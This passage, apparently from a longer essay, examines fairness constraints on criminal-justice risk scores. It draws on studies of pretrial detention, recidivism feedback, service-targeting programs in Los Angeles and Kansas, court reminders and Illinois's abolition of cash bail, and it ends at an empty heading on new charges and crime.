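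When incarceration was assumed to reduce reoffending, the recidivism rate oscillated instead of settling in 29% of the settings under the usual cut-off. A high rate led to more incarceration, which lowered the next rate. The lower rate then led to less incarceration, and the rate rose again. Researchers who tested only one round would find a different base rate depending on which round they chose.

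### A model in which equal error rates minimize crime

Zhang and colleagues assume that decisions change people afterward. People may also change their behavior in advance because they know the rule. In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) modeled this kind of deterrence, with a crime rate that depends on how a court decides guilt.

Each person compares what he would gain from a crime with his legal alternatives and the risk of punishment. The court's evidence is imperfect, so it convicts some innocent people. Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between a guilty person's chance of conviction and an innocent person's, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If the court convicted guilty and innocent people at the same rate, obeying the law would not reduce anyone's risk of punishment.

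Suppose the evidence has three levels.

| Evidence | Guilty people | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 70% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% |
| Strong | 60% | 10% |

Convicting only on strong evidence gives a difference of 60 − 10 = 50 points. Convicting on medium or strong evidence gives 90 − 30 = 60, and convicting everybody gives zero. The second rule deters crime best, and this calculation does not involve anyone's job prospects or other alternatives to crime. The main theorem of Jung and colleagues is that if the evidence is equally good for every group, the same rule is best for every group, so the error rates are also the same.

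A single cut-off on the probability of guilt does worse here. Suppose two equally large groups would have crime rates of 10% and 20% when guilty people are 60 points more likely to be convicted than innocent people. If that difference fell to 50 points, the first group's crime rate would rise to 15%, because its members would have less to lose by committing a crime. A court that convicts anyone at least 25% likely to be guilty would convict members of the second group on medium evidence, which makes them 27% likely to be guilty. It would not convict members of the first group on the same evidence, because they would be only 21% likely to be guilty even after their crime rate had risen to 15%. The first group is therefore deterred less and commits more crime than under the best rule.

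This reverses the result of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who took people's risks as fixed and found that a single risk cut-off prevents the most crime. Jung and colleagues instead let people respond to the rule, so their model is a counterexample to the claim that fairness constraints can never affect base rates.

Equal error rates do not necessarily remove the difference in base rates. In Jung and colleagues' example, the crime rates under the best rule are 10% and 20%, a larger gap than the 15% and 20% under the single cut-off. Closing the gap completely would mean weakening deterrence in the first group until its crime rate reached 20%. Jung and colleagues treat equal crime rates as a separate criterion and prove that pursuing it leads to more crime than equal deterrence does, unless the evidence is sufficiently better for the riskier group.

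The main theorem depends on three conditions:

1. People respond rationally to the decision rule.
2. The court receives evidence about every group at the same rate.
3. Equally guilty or innocent people in different groups produce the same distribution of evidence.

Jung and colleagues doubt that the second and third conditions hold exactly in most settings. They show that equal error rates among the people police inspect can still be best when police inspect groups at different rates. But when the evidence is more reliable for one group, the best rule generally has unequal error rates. If either condition fails, they suggest looking first at the unequal evidence, because a constraint on the decision "may be premature".

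The model also gives no weight to the harm of convicting innocent people, and the best rule in the example convicts 30% of them. The model concerns guilt for a past act, while a bail or parole score predicts a future one. Jung and colleagues argue that a rule meant to deter crime should use only information that depends on a person's choices. Few recidivism scores would meet that standard. The PSA, for example, adds points for youth, which a defendant cannot change by obeying the law.

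### Sentences in Philadelphia

All of these models need evidence on how punishment affects people later. Laufer looked for this evidence in Philadelphia, where judges had not historically used algorithms to determine sentences. Laufer started with the first 12,066 case summaries from 2011 and selected people convicted in the Court of Common Pleas, which hears the city's more serious cases. Laufer then recorded the new prison time they received up to two years after the end of their minimum sentence.

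Laufer used a linear regression to compare people with different maximum sentences, controlling for age, sex, race, prior record, the seriousness of the offense and reconstructed PSA scores. Because judges may treat crimes of the same legal grade differently, he ran a second regression on people convicted only of the most common charge, which covers making, selling or intending to sell drugs.

| | All convictions | Drug charge only |
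|---|---|---|
| People | 6,215 | 1,473 |
| Extra later sentence per extra day of sentence | 0.129 days | 0.094 days |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.080 to 0.177 | 0.005 to 0.182 |

If these estimates are causal, an extra year in a sentence leads to 47 more days in prison later, or 34 days for the drug group. The estimates became smaller and less certain over longer follow-up periods.

The regression cannot establish that the longer sentence was the cause. A judge who saw signs of danger missing from the case summary might have given a longer sentence to someone who was already more likely to return. Laufer acknowledges this problem and gives juvenile records as an example. The follow-up also lasts longer for people with longer minimum sentences, which may inflate the estimate.

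The outcome is prison time, which doesn't show whether people committed more crimes. Judges often punish repeat offenders more harshly, and officers may watch someone more closely after a long sentence. Either could produce the result without any change in behavior. The result is still relevant to a study of feedback because the new sentence becomes part of the person's record either way.

The data give little support for a growing racial gap. After release, Black defendants accumulated more new prison time than white defendants, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the controls included, the estimated difference was 8 fewer days for Black defendants, with a standard error of 15 days.

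### Does detention increase later offending?

Researchers can better estimate the effect of detention by comparing judges. Courts often assign cases more or less at random, and some judges detain more people than others. If defendants assigned to strict judges later do worse than similar defendants assigned to lenient ones, detention is the likely reason. This method measures the effect on people whose detention depends on which judge they get. These are also the people whom a change in a risk cut-off would most plausibly affect.

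Using this method, Dobbie and colleagues found that detention reduced crime and missed court dates before trial but had no detectable effect on future crime. This counts against the strongest version of the feedback argument, that each detention makes a person more dangerous. But the study also found that detention increased convictions, so a detained defendant's later risk scores can rise even if his behavior does not change.

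DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque (2025), in *Locked up and awaiting trial*, reached a less favorable conclusion about detention. They studied three jail systems in two American states, comparing changes over time between people who spent at least a week in jail and other defendants. Detention raised the odds of a missed court date or an arrest by roughly 50%, and the odds of a conviction by 36%. A 50% increase in odds would turn a 20% chance into about 27%. The study did not use random assignment, so its results depend more heavily on the two groups being comparable after statistical adjustment.

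Jaramillo and Mejía (2026) found the opposite effect on crime in Colombia. *Pretrial Detention and Recidivism in a High-Crime Environment* compares judges in Bogotá using cases from 2008 to 2018. Detention lowered the chance of rearrest by 9 percentage points, or about 32%, and the chance of new charges by 5.4 points. The reductions were concentrated among repeat offenders and people accused of property crimes, and were larger after longer detention. Jaramillo and Mejía suggest that detention may have made punishment more vivid or broken up criminal routines and networks.

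These differences matter for the theorems of Zhang and colleagues. If detention increases reoffending, as the American jail study suggests, a constraint that releases more people from a disadvantaged group could narrow the gap in base rates. In Bogotá, the same constraint could widen it. If detention has no lasting effect on behavior, the constraint would leave the true base rates roughly unchanged.

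The decision to convict may also deserve more attention than the decision to detain. In *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2025) used differences between judges in Virginia to separate the effect of a felony conviction from the effect of incarceration. Conviction without incarceration led to a large and lasting increase in recidivism compared with dismissal. Incarceration reduced recidivism compared with conviction alone, but only in the short run, as one would expect if people commit fewer offenses while they are locked up.

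*Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* measures new felony charges, convictions and sentences to jail or prison over about two decades of cases. *Understanding the Revolving Door of Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, a brief on the research by Humphries, van Dijk and colleagues, gives two possible reasons why a conviction could increase these outcomes. A conviction can make it harder to find work, which may lead to more crime. It can also make prosecutors more likely to bring charges and judges more likely to impose harsh sentences, even if the person behaves as before. A risk model trained on these records would learn a higher risk in both cases. A fairness constraint on a bail score could affect these convictions only indirectly, by keeping more defendants out of jail, where they would face more pressure to plead guilty.

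## Los Angeles: using predictions to offer services

Keeping someone out of jail may spare them a guilty plea or a lost job, but it does not treat an addiction or provide housing. Some researchers therefore want to use court data to learn what would lower a person's risk, and to use predictions mainly to decide whom to help. The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which handles misdemeanor cases, worked with researchers to design such a program with a fairness constraint.

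### Predictors and causes

*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) criticizes both sides of the COMPAS dispute for accepting forecasting as the purpose of a risk tool. It calls for tools that help officials diagnose why people reoffend and find out what would stop them.

The earliest tools had a similar purpose. In the 1920s, professionals assessed offenders to choose their treatment. In the 1970s, designers switched to regressions on facts that officials could not change, such as age and criminal record. Later tools added "needs" that a program might address, such as unemployment and drug use. But designers still chose these needs by regression, which selects factors that correlate with rearrest, whether or not they cause it.

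Barabas and colleagues borrow an example from Seth Prins and Adam Reich, in which intensive policing causes both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Suppose 1,000 people leave jail, half for a heavily policed neighborhood, where resentment is more common, and half for a lightly policed one. Police rearrest 60% of people in the first neighborhood and 20% in the second, whatever their attitudes toward the police.

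| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed | Rearrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resent the police | 400 people, 240 rearrests | 100 people, 20 rearrests | 52% |
| Do not resent the police | 100 people, 60 rearrests | 400 people, 80 rearrests | 28% |

A regression without data on policing would give resentment a large weight, but a course that ended everybody's resentment would prevent none of the 400 rearrests. Policing the first neighborhood like the second would reduce rearrests to 200. That change might still not reduce crime, because people in the two neighborhoods may offend equally often. Studying causes therefore requires an accurate label as much as prediction does.

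A regression can also miss a cause of rearrest. If nobody in the file has steady work, unemployment cannot explain why police rearrested some people and not others, so the regression will give it no weight, even though a jobs program might lower everyone's risk. Barabas and colleagues think risk tools miss poverty and other social conditions partly for this reason.

Barabas and colleagues propose causal inference as the remedy. Researchers would offer a service to people chosen at random and compare their later outcomes with those of everyone else. Where an experiment is impossible or unethical, they would compare similar people who did and did not receive the service. They would use machine learning only to suggest which causes to test. Such evidence was scarce when the paper was written. It cites a large survey in which only 16% of the criminal justice interventions had been tested in a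 randomized experiment.

### High risk and high benefit

Barabas and colleagues go too far in ruling out machine learning for prediction. If a program has 100 places, its staff have to choose 100 people, and a prediction may be the best available way to choose them. But the people at highest risk are not necessarily those the program would help most.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four types by what would happen under each of two decisions. The paper compares release with cash bail, but the same types apply to offering a service. The table describes two hypothetical groups of 100 people.

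| Type | Without the service | With the service | High-risk group | Medium-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No arrest | No arrest | 18 | 47 |
| Preventable | Arrest | No arrest | 6 | 20 |
| Backlash | No arrest | Arrest | 2 | 3 |
| Hopeless | Arrest | Arrest | 74 | 30 |

A person's risk without the service is the chance that he is in the preventable or hopeless row, which is 80% in the high-risk group and 50% in the medium-risk group. The benefit of serving a group is the number of people in the preventable row minus the number in the backlash row. Serving the high-risk group would lead to 4 fewer arrests and serving the medium-risk group to 17 fewer, so a program that served people with the highest scores first would prevent fewer arrests than one that started with the medium-risk group.

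Nobody can observe an individual's type, because we see what happens to each person either with the service or without it, never both. A trial can still estimate the benefit for a group by comparing arrest rates with and without the service. "Hopeless" refers only to the service being offered. Someone who would not be helped by a phone call might stay out of jail if he had somewhere to live.

The link between a person's predicted risk and how much a service helps them can be weak. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a study of unemployment services in which the predicted length of someone's unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. It adds that there can be strong moral reasons to serve people in the greatest need first, even if others would benefit more.

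### The Los Angeles list

The City Attorney's Office had set up a Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion Unit for people who kept returning with new misdemeanor cases. The unit wanted to offer each of them a social services plan instead of an ordinary sentence. But prosecutors had very little time between a booking and a decision, and some records were on paper, so staff would have to research a person's history and write the plan before the next arrest. They could do this for only a small number of people.

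*Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes the model built to choose those people. The data came from the office's case management system and covered 1995 to 2017. The system had no permanent identification number for each person, so the researchers matched names, birth dates, addresses and license numbers to link about 2.5 million cases to 1.5 million people. They included only people with more than one earlier case or booking. The label was whether a person had any new jail booking or City Attorney case within six months.

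On January 1, 2017, the model covered 415,614 people, of whom 18,374, or 4.4%, had a new booking or case by the end of June. The researchers considered 150 people a reasonable workload for the unit. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109, or 73%, had a new booking or case. In a later test on data the researchers did not have when they built the model, 104 of the top 150 did. Age, the number of recent cases and the time since the last one were among the most useful features.

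### Who bears the mistakes when a flag brings help

In a bail decision, a false positive can put someone in jail. In Los Angeles, it would mean that staff had prepared a plan for someone who never came back. That wastes their time but doesn't affect him, since the plan takes effect only if he has a new case. A false negative would be worse for the person, who would return with no plan ready.

Rodolfa and colleagues therefore compared groups by recall (the true positive rate), which here is the share of people with a new booking or case who were on the list. The list had 150 places and more than 18,000 people returned, so recall could not exceed about 0.8% overall. Equal recall means that people who return are equally likely to have a plan whichever group they belong to, although most will not have one.

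Selecting the 150 people with the highest scores did not meet this standard. Recall was 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the best-served group, while Hispanic people were considerably underrepresented. To equalize recall, the researchers ranked each group separately and used a past period with known outcomes to decide how many people to select from each.

Suppose 200 people in one group and 100 in another returned during that period. To reach a recall of 2%, the list must include four of the 200 and two of the 100. If the five highest-scoring people in the first group include four who returned, and the four highest-scoring in the second include two, the next list should take the top five from the first group and the top four from the second. The procedure continues down both rankings in this way until the list is full.

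With 150 places, equal recall lowered the share of listed people who returned from 72.7% to 70.7%, which means about three more unused plans. This loss was much smaller than the loss from equal false positive rates in the Broward experiment. Some people with high scores still lose their places to others with lower scores. The separate lists also depend on race, so they could face legal challenges like those to race-specific cut-offs in bail decisions.

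The office could equalize recall without taking anyone off the original list by expanding it to 218 people. Rodolfa and colleagues also offered a version that sets each group's recall in proportion to its recorded base rate, so recall for Black people would be about 1.6 times recall for white people. This version would need 228 places, or could keep 150 with the same small loss of accuracy. The researchers hoped that giving more help to groups with higher base rates would eventually equalize the groups' recidivism rates.

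That hope depends on whether the services work, whether they work equally well for each group, and how many people they reach. Because a return triggers each plan, the plan can prevent only later returns. A list of 150 would reach about 106 of the 18,374 people who returned in six months, or 0.6%. Even if every plan stopped all later returns, a program of that size could change some people's lives but would barely affect the city's base rates.

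### Arrests, need and pressure to accept

When the paper appeared in January 2020, the office was setting up the system internally and still exploring how to use the predictions in its daily work. The paper does not report that anyone had received services because of the list. It measures how well the model identified people who returned, but not whether a plan would have helped them or reduced reoffending.

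The list also depends on past and future arrests. Rodolfa and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem than usual because the office would act only when a person had a new case, so a new case was the right event to predict. That is a good defense of the label for planning the office's work, but a weaker one if the purpose is to share help according to need. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two neighborhoods need drug treatment, and police book 300 of them in one neighborhood and 150 in the other. A recall of 2% in both neighborhoods would produce six plans in the first and three in the second, although the need is the same.

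Label bias would then direct more help to the people whom police arrest most readily, which might partly make up for the arrests if the help is worth having. But the services in Los Angeles would have come through diversion, a conditional plea agreement or a stayed sentence. A defendant who refuses such an offer, or accepts it and then misses treatment, may face the usual punishment. His acceptance is therefore weak evidence that he wanted the service.

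Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the extra attention will benefit defendants, and they want the office to test this regularly. If the assumption is wrong, equal recall would distribute a burden equally. They also warn that the scores could do harm if another agency used them. A list of people likely to return could help a social worker prepare, but a prosecutor could use the same list to seek harsher sentences.

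### Estimating risk without help

A successful program can also bias the data used to train the next model. Suppose people with a certain kind of file have a 60% chance of a new arrest without help and 30% with it. If a county has been helping half of them, its records will show a rate of 45%, and a model trained on those records will estimate their risk at 45%. If the county then limits its services to people with a risk above 50%, this group will lose the help because the help lowered its recorded rate below the cutoff.

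Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose predicting the risk under one specified decision, usually the decision not to intervene. Let T be 1 if a person received help and 0 if not, let X be the information in his file, and let Y⁰ be the outcome he would have without help. An ordinary model estimates P(Y=1 given X), which mixes people who did and did not receive help. A counterfactual risk assessment estimates P(Y⁰=1 given X), which is 60% in the example. It requires three assumptions:

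- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome of someone who received no help is his outcome without help, and helping one person does not affect another. This would fail if treating one man's addiction also kept his brother out of trouble.
- **Exchangeability.** The file contains everything that influenced both the decision to help and what would have happened without help. Weighting the outcomes of released defendants depends on the same condition.
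- **Positivity.** Every kind of person in the data had some chance of receiving no help, just as weighting requires every kind of defendant to have had some chance of release.

If all three hold, then

P(Y⁰=1 given X) = P(Y=1 given X and T=0)

and an analyst can train the model on people who received no help. Testing it only on those people would be misleading, however, because they may differ from the people whom the agency helped. Coston and colleagues instead estimate the average risk without help for everyone as

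average of [s(X) + (1 − T)/(1 − π(X)) × (Y − s(X))]

where s(X) is a model's estimate of the risk without help and π(X) is the chance that the person received help. The second term uses people without help to correct the model. Suppose 100 people have identical files, the model gives each a 30% risk, and half receive help. If 20 of the 50 without help have a new arrest, the model expected only 15, so it was short by 5. Dividing by the 50% chance of receiving no help turns 5 into 10, and spreading that over 100 people adds 10 points. The corrected estimate is 40%, which matches the rate among those without help.

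This is called doubly robust estimation because the result can still be valid if only one of the two models, the risk model or the model of who receives help, is correct. It cannot correct for a failure of exchangeability.

The researchers tested the approach on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The agency had to decide whether to investigate each family, and the models predicted whether someone would call about the family again within six months. An ordinary model underestimated the risk for families that the agency had investigated, apparently because the investigations and services had helped. If half of all calls led to an investigation, the ordinary model would have screened out nearly half of the highest-risk cases, where the agency had placed a child outside the home. The counterfactual model would have kept 73% of them. These placements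 reflect social workers' judgments, so they are an imperfect measure of the true risk.

### Fairness when past help affects the label

Earlier services can create a base-rate difference in the records, just as unequal policing can. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups would reoffend without help. An agency has helped 30 of the 40 in group A and 10 of the 40 in group B, and its help always works. The records will then show 10 reoffenders per 100 people in group A and 30 in group B.

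A score that perfectly identifies the 40 people in each group would appear to have a false positive rate of 33% in group A (30 of 90) and 14% in group B (10 of 70). The apparent false positives are the people the service helped. An analyst who equalized these rates by removing flags from group A could deny help to people who need it.

Coston and colleagues prove that equality between groups in recorded outcomes implies equality in the outcomes they would have had without help only under strict conditions. These conditions are unlikely to hold when officials intervene more readily in one group. In their experiments, a standard fairness correction could widen the gap it was meant to close when they measured that gap by people's risk without help.

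A counterfactual risk assessment still does not show who would benefit, because preventable and hopeless people have the same outcome without help. The "triage score" of Imai and colleagues would estimate the chance that a person belongs to each of the four types and combine those chances with the values that officials attach to each outcome. The researchers have not built such a score for any court, but they applied the reasoning to a trial in four Utah counties, where judges saw the PSA for randomly selected defendants.

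Exchangeability was unusually plausible in Utah because judges decided without a hearing and the researchers obtained the files the judges had read, including the officer's sworn account of the arrest. Cases in which the PSA favored release but the judge required cash bail made up 52.7% of cases when judges did not see the PSA and 46.1% when they did. Whether the more lenient decisions were better depended on how harmful bail and crime were assumed to be, and on how much weight an unnecessary bail order deserved. Officials can use the method to see what follows from their values, but they have to choose those values themselves.

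### Mental health outreach in Kansas

A randomized trial can measure the effect of a service without assuming that the files are complete. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues ran one in Johnson County, Kansas, described in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025). They used a model to rank people who had left jail in the previous three years and had a history of mental health needs, including substance use. Each month, a crisis team tried to reach 100 people from high-, medium- and low-risk tiers, first by phone and then by visiting their homes. A randomly assigned control group received no extra outreach.

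The outreach had its largest and most consistent effects in the highest-risk tier, although the team had expected that people in that tier might need too much help for outreach to make a difference.

| Highest-risk tier, following year | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a county mental health service | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Arrest in the county's two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
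| New jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

The trial gives good evidence that outreach led people to use the county's services, but only weak evidence that it kept them out of jail. The 95% confidence interval for jail bookings runs from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of 5. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, reducing jail bookings by about 40% and forcing a switch from home visits to letters. The paper gives inconsistent sample sizes, with 3,221 participants in the text and 1,523 in a table.

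If the pattern across tiers is real, choosing people by risk worked well in Kansas, unlike in the imaginary program above. The fairness problem was similar to the one in Los Angeles. Among people who returned to jail, the unadjusted model selected white people at a rate 50% higher than others, and the researchers found they could equalize recall without losing accuracy. People could ignore the call or refuse help without affecting a criminal case, so they were under less pressure to accept than if the offer had come from a prosecutor.

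### Reminders to come to court

The evidence is stronger for a much simpler service, text-message reminders of court dates. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to receive reminders or none. The texts arrived seven days, three days and one day before each court date, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese.

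| | No reminders | Reminders | 95% confidence interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% | 0.9 to 4.1 points |
| Warrant at any court date | 20.7% | 17.6% | 1.1 to 5.1 points |
| Jailed for a missed court date | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.2 to 2.6 points |

Jailing for missed court dates fell by about a fifth, or one fewer person jailed for every 71 who received reminders. At roughly 60 cents per defendant per case, the messages cost about $43 for each person kept out of jail. Of five earlier trials that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list, two found clear reductions in missed court dates, of 26% and 39%. Two others found smaller reductions, and one found a slightly higher rate of warrants, but these three results could have been due to chance.

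The Santa Clara trial did not measure whether court reminders reduce new crimes. Reminders can still improve the records behind a risk score, because the PSA adds points for past missed court dates. In those records, someone who forgot a hearing can look like someone who fled. A reminder can prevent the missed date from happening and being recorded, whereas a fairness constraint on the finished score would leave it in the person's file.

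Reminders are also cheap enough to send to everyone with a working phone number, so a county does not need to rank people by risk or set a constraint on who receives help. But reminders do little for a defendant who has no phone, cannot leave work or cannot reach the courthouse. *Illinois Is Helping People Awaiting Trial Get Back to Court* (Covert, 2026) describes a man without a car whose new home was a six-hour walk from his court. Illinois has been offering free services to people on pretrial release in a four-county pilot, which federal budget cuts now threaten. The pilot is not a randomized trial, so it cannot show how much the services help as clearly as the Santa Clara experiment can.

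## Illinois: changing the rules for pretrial detention

In September 2023, Illinois became the first American state to abolish cash bail completely, under the Pretrial Fairness Act, which also limits the cases in which a judge may hold someone until trial. Unlike a fairness constraint, which changes who gets a high-risk flag, the law changes what a court may do to people it considers risky. The law professor Sandra Mayson had argued for this kind of change four years earlier.

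### Mayson's argument about prediction

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) compares prediction to a mirror of the past. Every forecast depends on the assumption that traits associated with crime before will be associated with it again. If the records contain more arrests of Black people, any competent method will predict more arrests of Black people. Removing race and the features linked to it from the data does not prevent this, because when an outcome correlates with race, the facts that predict that outcome will too.

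Mayson rejects equalizing the predictions, for reasons that depend on why the base rates differ. If arrests misrepresent offending, analysts could correct the distortion only if they knew its size, which they almost never do. Blum and Stangl's theorem is a partial exception that applies only to groups with equal true base rates.

If the groups really offend at different rates, equalizing error rates may not reduce the total burden of mistakes on Black communities. Applying the equalized-odds adjustment to ProPublica's data, for example, raises total errors about Black defendants from 1,337 to 1,419, although fewer of those errors are false positives.

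Mayson also calls the demand for equal error rates incoherent. Nobody knows at a bail hearing who will reoffend, so a tool can only treat people alike according to their estimated risk, not according to whether they will actually reoffend. This is a good reason not to build error rates into the score, but a weaker reason not to check them afterward. A hospital cannot know in advance which patients will die, yet it can learn something by comparing death rates later. The objection therefore does not rule out Hellman's use of unequal errors as a reason to investigate.

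### Changing the response to risk

Mayson first proposes deciding which harms justify a prediction. A typical arrest is for something minor, so "any arrest" is a poor substitute for serious crime. If serious crime is too rare to predict well, a court should not switch to a more common event just because it is easier to predict. Mayson credits the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing with recognizing this problem when it decided not to give judges risk scores for violence because its predictions were too inaccurate.

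The second proposal is that the state should not coerce people because of a risk it cannot measure without racial distortion. This could rule out a great deal of coercion, since even the chance of an arrest for assault varies widely between cities. Mayson accepts that, for some crimes, the records may be too unreliable to support any prediction.

When a court can measure risk reliably, Mayson wants it to usually respond with support, such as housing, treatment or help getting a driver's license back. Courts could still detain people who pose an acute threat. Risk scores would still be useful, and they would need to be as accurate as possible for each race. False positives would matter less, as in Los Angeles.

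One of Mayson's examples is a federal reentry court in Philadelphia for people at medium to high risk of violent reoffending. Over eleven years, 15% of its participants were rearrested or had their release revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the program. The comparison was not randomized, so people who were already more likely to succeed may have been more likely to join. Mayson, who had volunteered there, also warns that some police programs promise social services and harsher punishment to people at high risk of violence, but tend to deliver only the punishment.

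Mayson would also use a score's racial disparities to find problems outside the score itself. Some designers of risk tools have found that past arrests and misdemeanor convictions are weaker evidence of future risk for Black people than for others. This suggests that police and prosecutors pursued Black people more readily for the same conduct, which is a reason to change enforcement as well as the score.

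### Judges without algorithms

In 2018, more than 100 civil rights organizations said that courts should not use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. Mayson objects that judges would then make the same kind of prediction themselves. They would still carry past inequalities forward by looking at criminal records, and they would add biases of their own. An auditor can test an algorithm on thousands of files, but a judge may not know why one defendant seemed more dangerous than another.

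Mayson concedes that the evidence for algorithms is not conclusive. In one experiment, people with no legal training predicted recidivism nearly as well as COMPAS. An algorithm can also spread a mistake across a whole state, and judges may trust it too much because it looks scientific. The argument for algorithms is strongest when the alternative is a judge's unaided guess. It is weaker against a law that reduces the role of that guess by limiting detention to certain charges and requiring strong evidence.

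### Whom Illinois may detain

Illinois law now presumes that every defendant is eligible for release. A judge can order detention only if prosecutors ask for it, and only for the charges listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Denial of pretrial release*, the section of the criminal code on detention. The list includes:

- felonies that carry a mandatory prison sentence
- violent felonies such as murder and robbery, along with residential burglary
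- domestic battery, stalking and violations of protective orders
- most sex offenses
- many gun offenses, including some kinds of illegal possession

For these charges, the prosecutor must show that the defendant endangers a person or the community. A separate provision covers defendants who are likely to flee on purpose, but not those who might forget a hearing. It applies to the listed felonies and to any other felony above the lowest class.

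The procedure has several steps:

1. The prosecutor files a petition at the first court appearance, or within 21 days of the defendant's arrest and release.
2. The judge holds a hearing immediately. If either side needs more time, the hearing must take place within 24 or 48 hours, depending on the charge. The defendant has a lawyer and can present witnesses.
3. The prosecutor must prove three things by clear and convincing evidence: that the defendant very probably committed the offense, that the specific facts of the case show a real and present threat (or a high likelihood of flight), and that no conditions of release would be enough to deal with it.
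4. A judge who orders detention must explain in writing why less restrictive conditions would not work, and must reconsider at every later court appearance. The trial must start within 90 days, not counting certain delays.

The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that if the evidence is insufficient for detention, a court must consider conditions of release (Illinois State Bar Association, *People v. Cousins*, 2025).

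The third step resembles Mayson's first proposal because it specifies the risk that matters and excludes a general likelihood of rearrest. It also makes detention a last resort. However, the law does not require the state to offer help, and it does not address whether the records behind a judgment of danger are racially distorted.

The effect of these rules depends heavily on prosecutors. Capitol News Illinois reported that about 52% of the cases investigated by the state's pretrial services office included a charge eligible for detention, that prosecutors asked for detention in 62% of those, and that judges granted 63% of the requests. For every 1,000 cases investigated, that is 520 eligible for detention, 322 petitions and 203 detentions. The charge list excluded almost half of the cases before anyone assessed the defendant's risk.

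### What a score may do

A judge in Illinois may not deny release solely because of a risk assessment tool. The same provision requires individualized decisions and does not allow any single factor to decide them. But a score can still change the outcome. Suppose a judge is undecided after hearing the evidence, and a PSA score of 6 out of 6 leads him to order detention. The score was not the sole basis for the decision, even though he would have released the defendant without it.

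Pretrial staff in Cook County, which includes Chicago, use the PSA to guide judges, according to the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice's *Changing Landscapes* (2026). Judges would see much of the same information without the PSA. The statute lets them consider a violent criminal history and whether the defendant was already on probation, parole or awaiting trial in another case. If past policing or sentencing gave one group longer records, those records can affect the decision through the score, the judge's own reading of the file, or both.

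Another section of the code, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Statewide risk-assessment tool*, allows the Illinois Supreme Court to adopt one tool for the whole state. The court is to consider a tool that does not discriminate by race, gender, education, socioeconomic status or neighborhood, but the section does not name a fairness criterion. It could be read as calling for a tool that ignores race and neighborhood, or for one with equal error rates across groups. When base rates are unequal, a tool could not meet every reading at once.

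### Jail populations

Cook County's jail population fell by 14%, or nearly 800 people, between the day before the law took effect and January 1, 2024. Monthly admissions fell by about 280, according to *What's Driving Increases in the Cook County Jail Population?* by Olson, Griffin and Stemen. All three work at Loyola University Chicago's Center for Criminal Justice, which is evaluating the law.

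Jail populations often change with the seasons, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The Loyola Center for Criminal Justice's *The Short Term Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act* therefore compared late 2023 with the seasonal pattern from 2014 to 2022. Jail bookings and populations fell more than expected from that pattern. This is the best evidence that the law reduced jailing at first, though it covers only a few months, and something else could have changed at the same time.

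The reduction did not last everywhere. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) found that average populations had fallen by 14% in urban counties and 25% in rural ones in the first year. By July 2025, the statewide total was still below its earlier level, but Cook, Lake and Kane counties were holding more people before trial than they had under cash bail. Cook County Jail held more than 5,800 people on an average day in early 2026, according to The Chicago Reporter's *Illinois ended cash bail* (2026). The Loyola figures imply that it held about 5,600 just before the law took effect.

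One possible reason is that violations of release conditions accumulate over time. The strict rules apply to the first detention decision, but a judge can later jail someone for up to 30 days for missing a hearing. A judge can also revoke release after a new charge, even if neither that charge nor the original one would have allowed detention initially. People working in the courts told Olson and colleagues that such cases were increasing, and the researchers were still checking this against court data.

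Many more people are also under supervision. The number of people either in jail before trial or under pretrial supervision rose by 17% statewide in the first two years, and the number under supervision in rural counties rose by 138%. Olson and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to a new state agency rather than to the law. The agency provides supervision in counties that previously had none. More supervision could lead to more recorded violations.

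The law's effect is also difficult to measure in Cook County. The Civic Federation's *Evaluation of the Pretrial Fairness Act's Implementation in Cook County* notes that the county's courts had already adopted many of the law's procedures. Comparing the months before and after September 2023 would miss the effect of those earlier changes.

### Missed court dates

So far, the evidence points to little overall change in court attendance, although opponents of the law feared that people would stop coming to court if they had no money at stake. Griffin (2024), in *The PFA at One Year*, reported that warrants for missed hearings had not increased. The Washington Examiner's *Illinois experiment eliminating cash bail hasn’t shown crime spike one year in* reports that the statewide failure-to-appear rate fell from 17% to 15%.

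The Daily Herald also reported a fall, but from a higher starting rate of 25.1%, so the two articles probably use different measures. It reported an increase, from 28.1% to 31%, among people charged with felonies for which the law no longer allows detention. This group may be more useful to study, because the law guarantees their release. But the people released in the two periods may differ, because under cash bail those who could not pay stayed in jail and could not miss court dates while free.

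An earlier reform in Cook County had a similar result. After a 2017 order on bail, the failure-to-appear rate among released felony defendants rose from 17% to 20%, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County. The share accused of a new crime stayed at about 17%.

### New charges and crime

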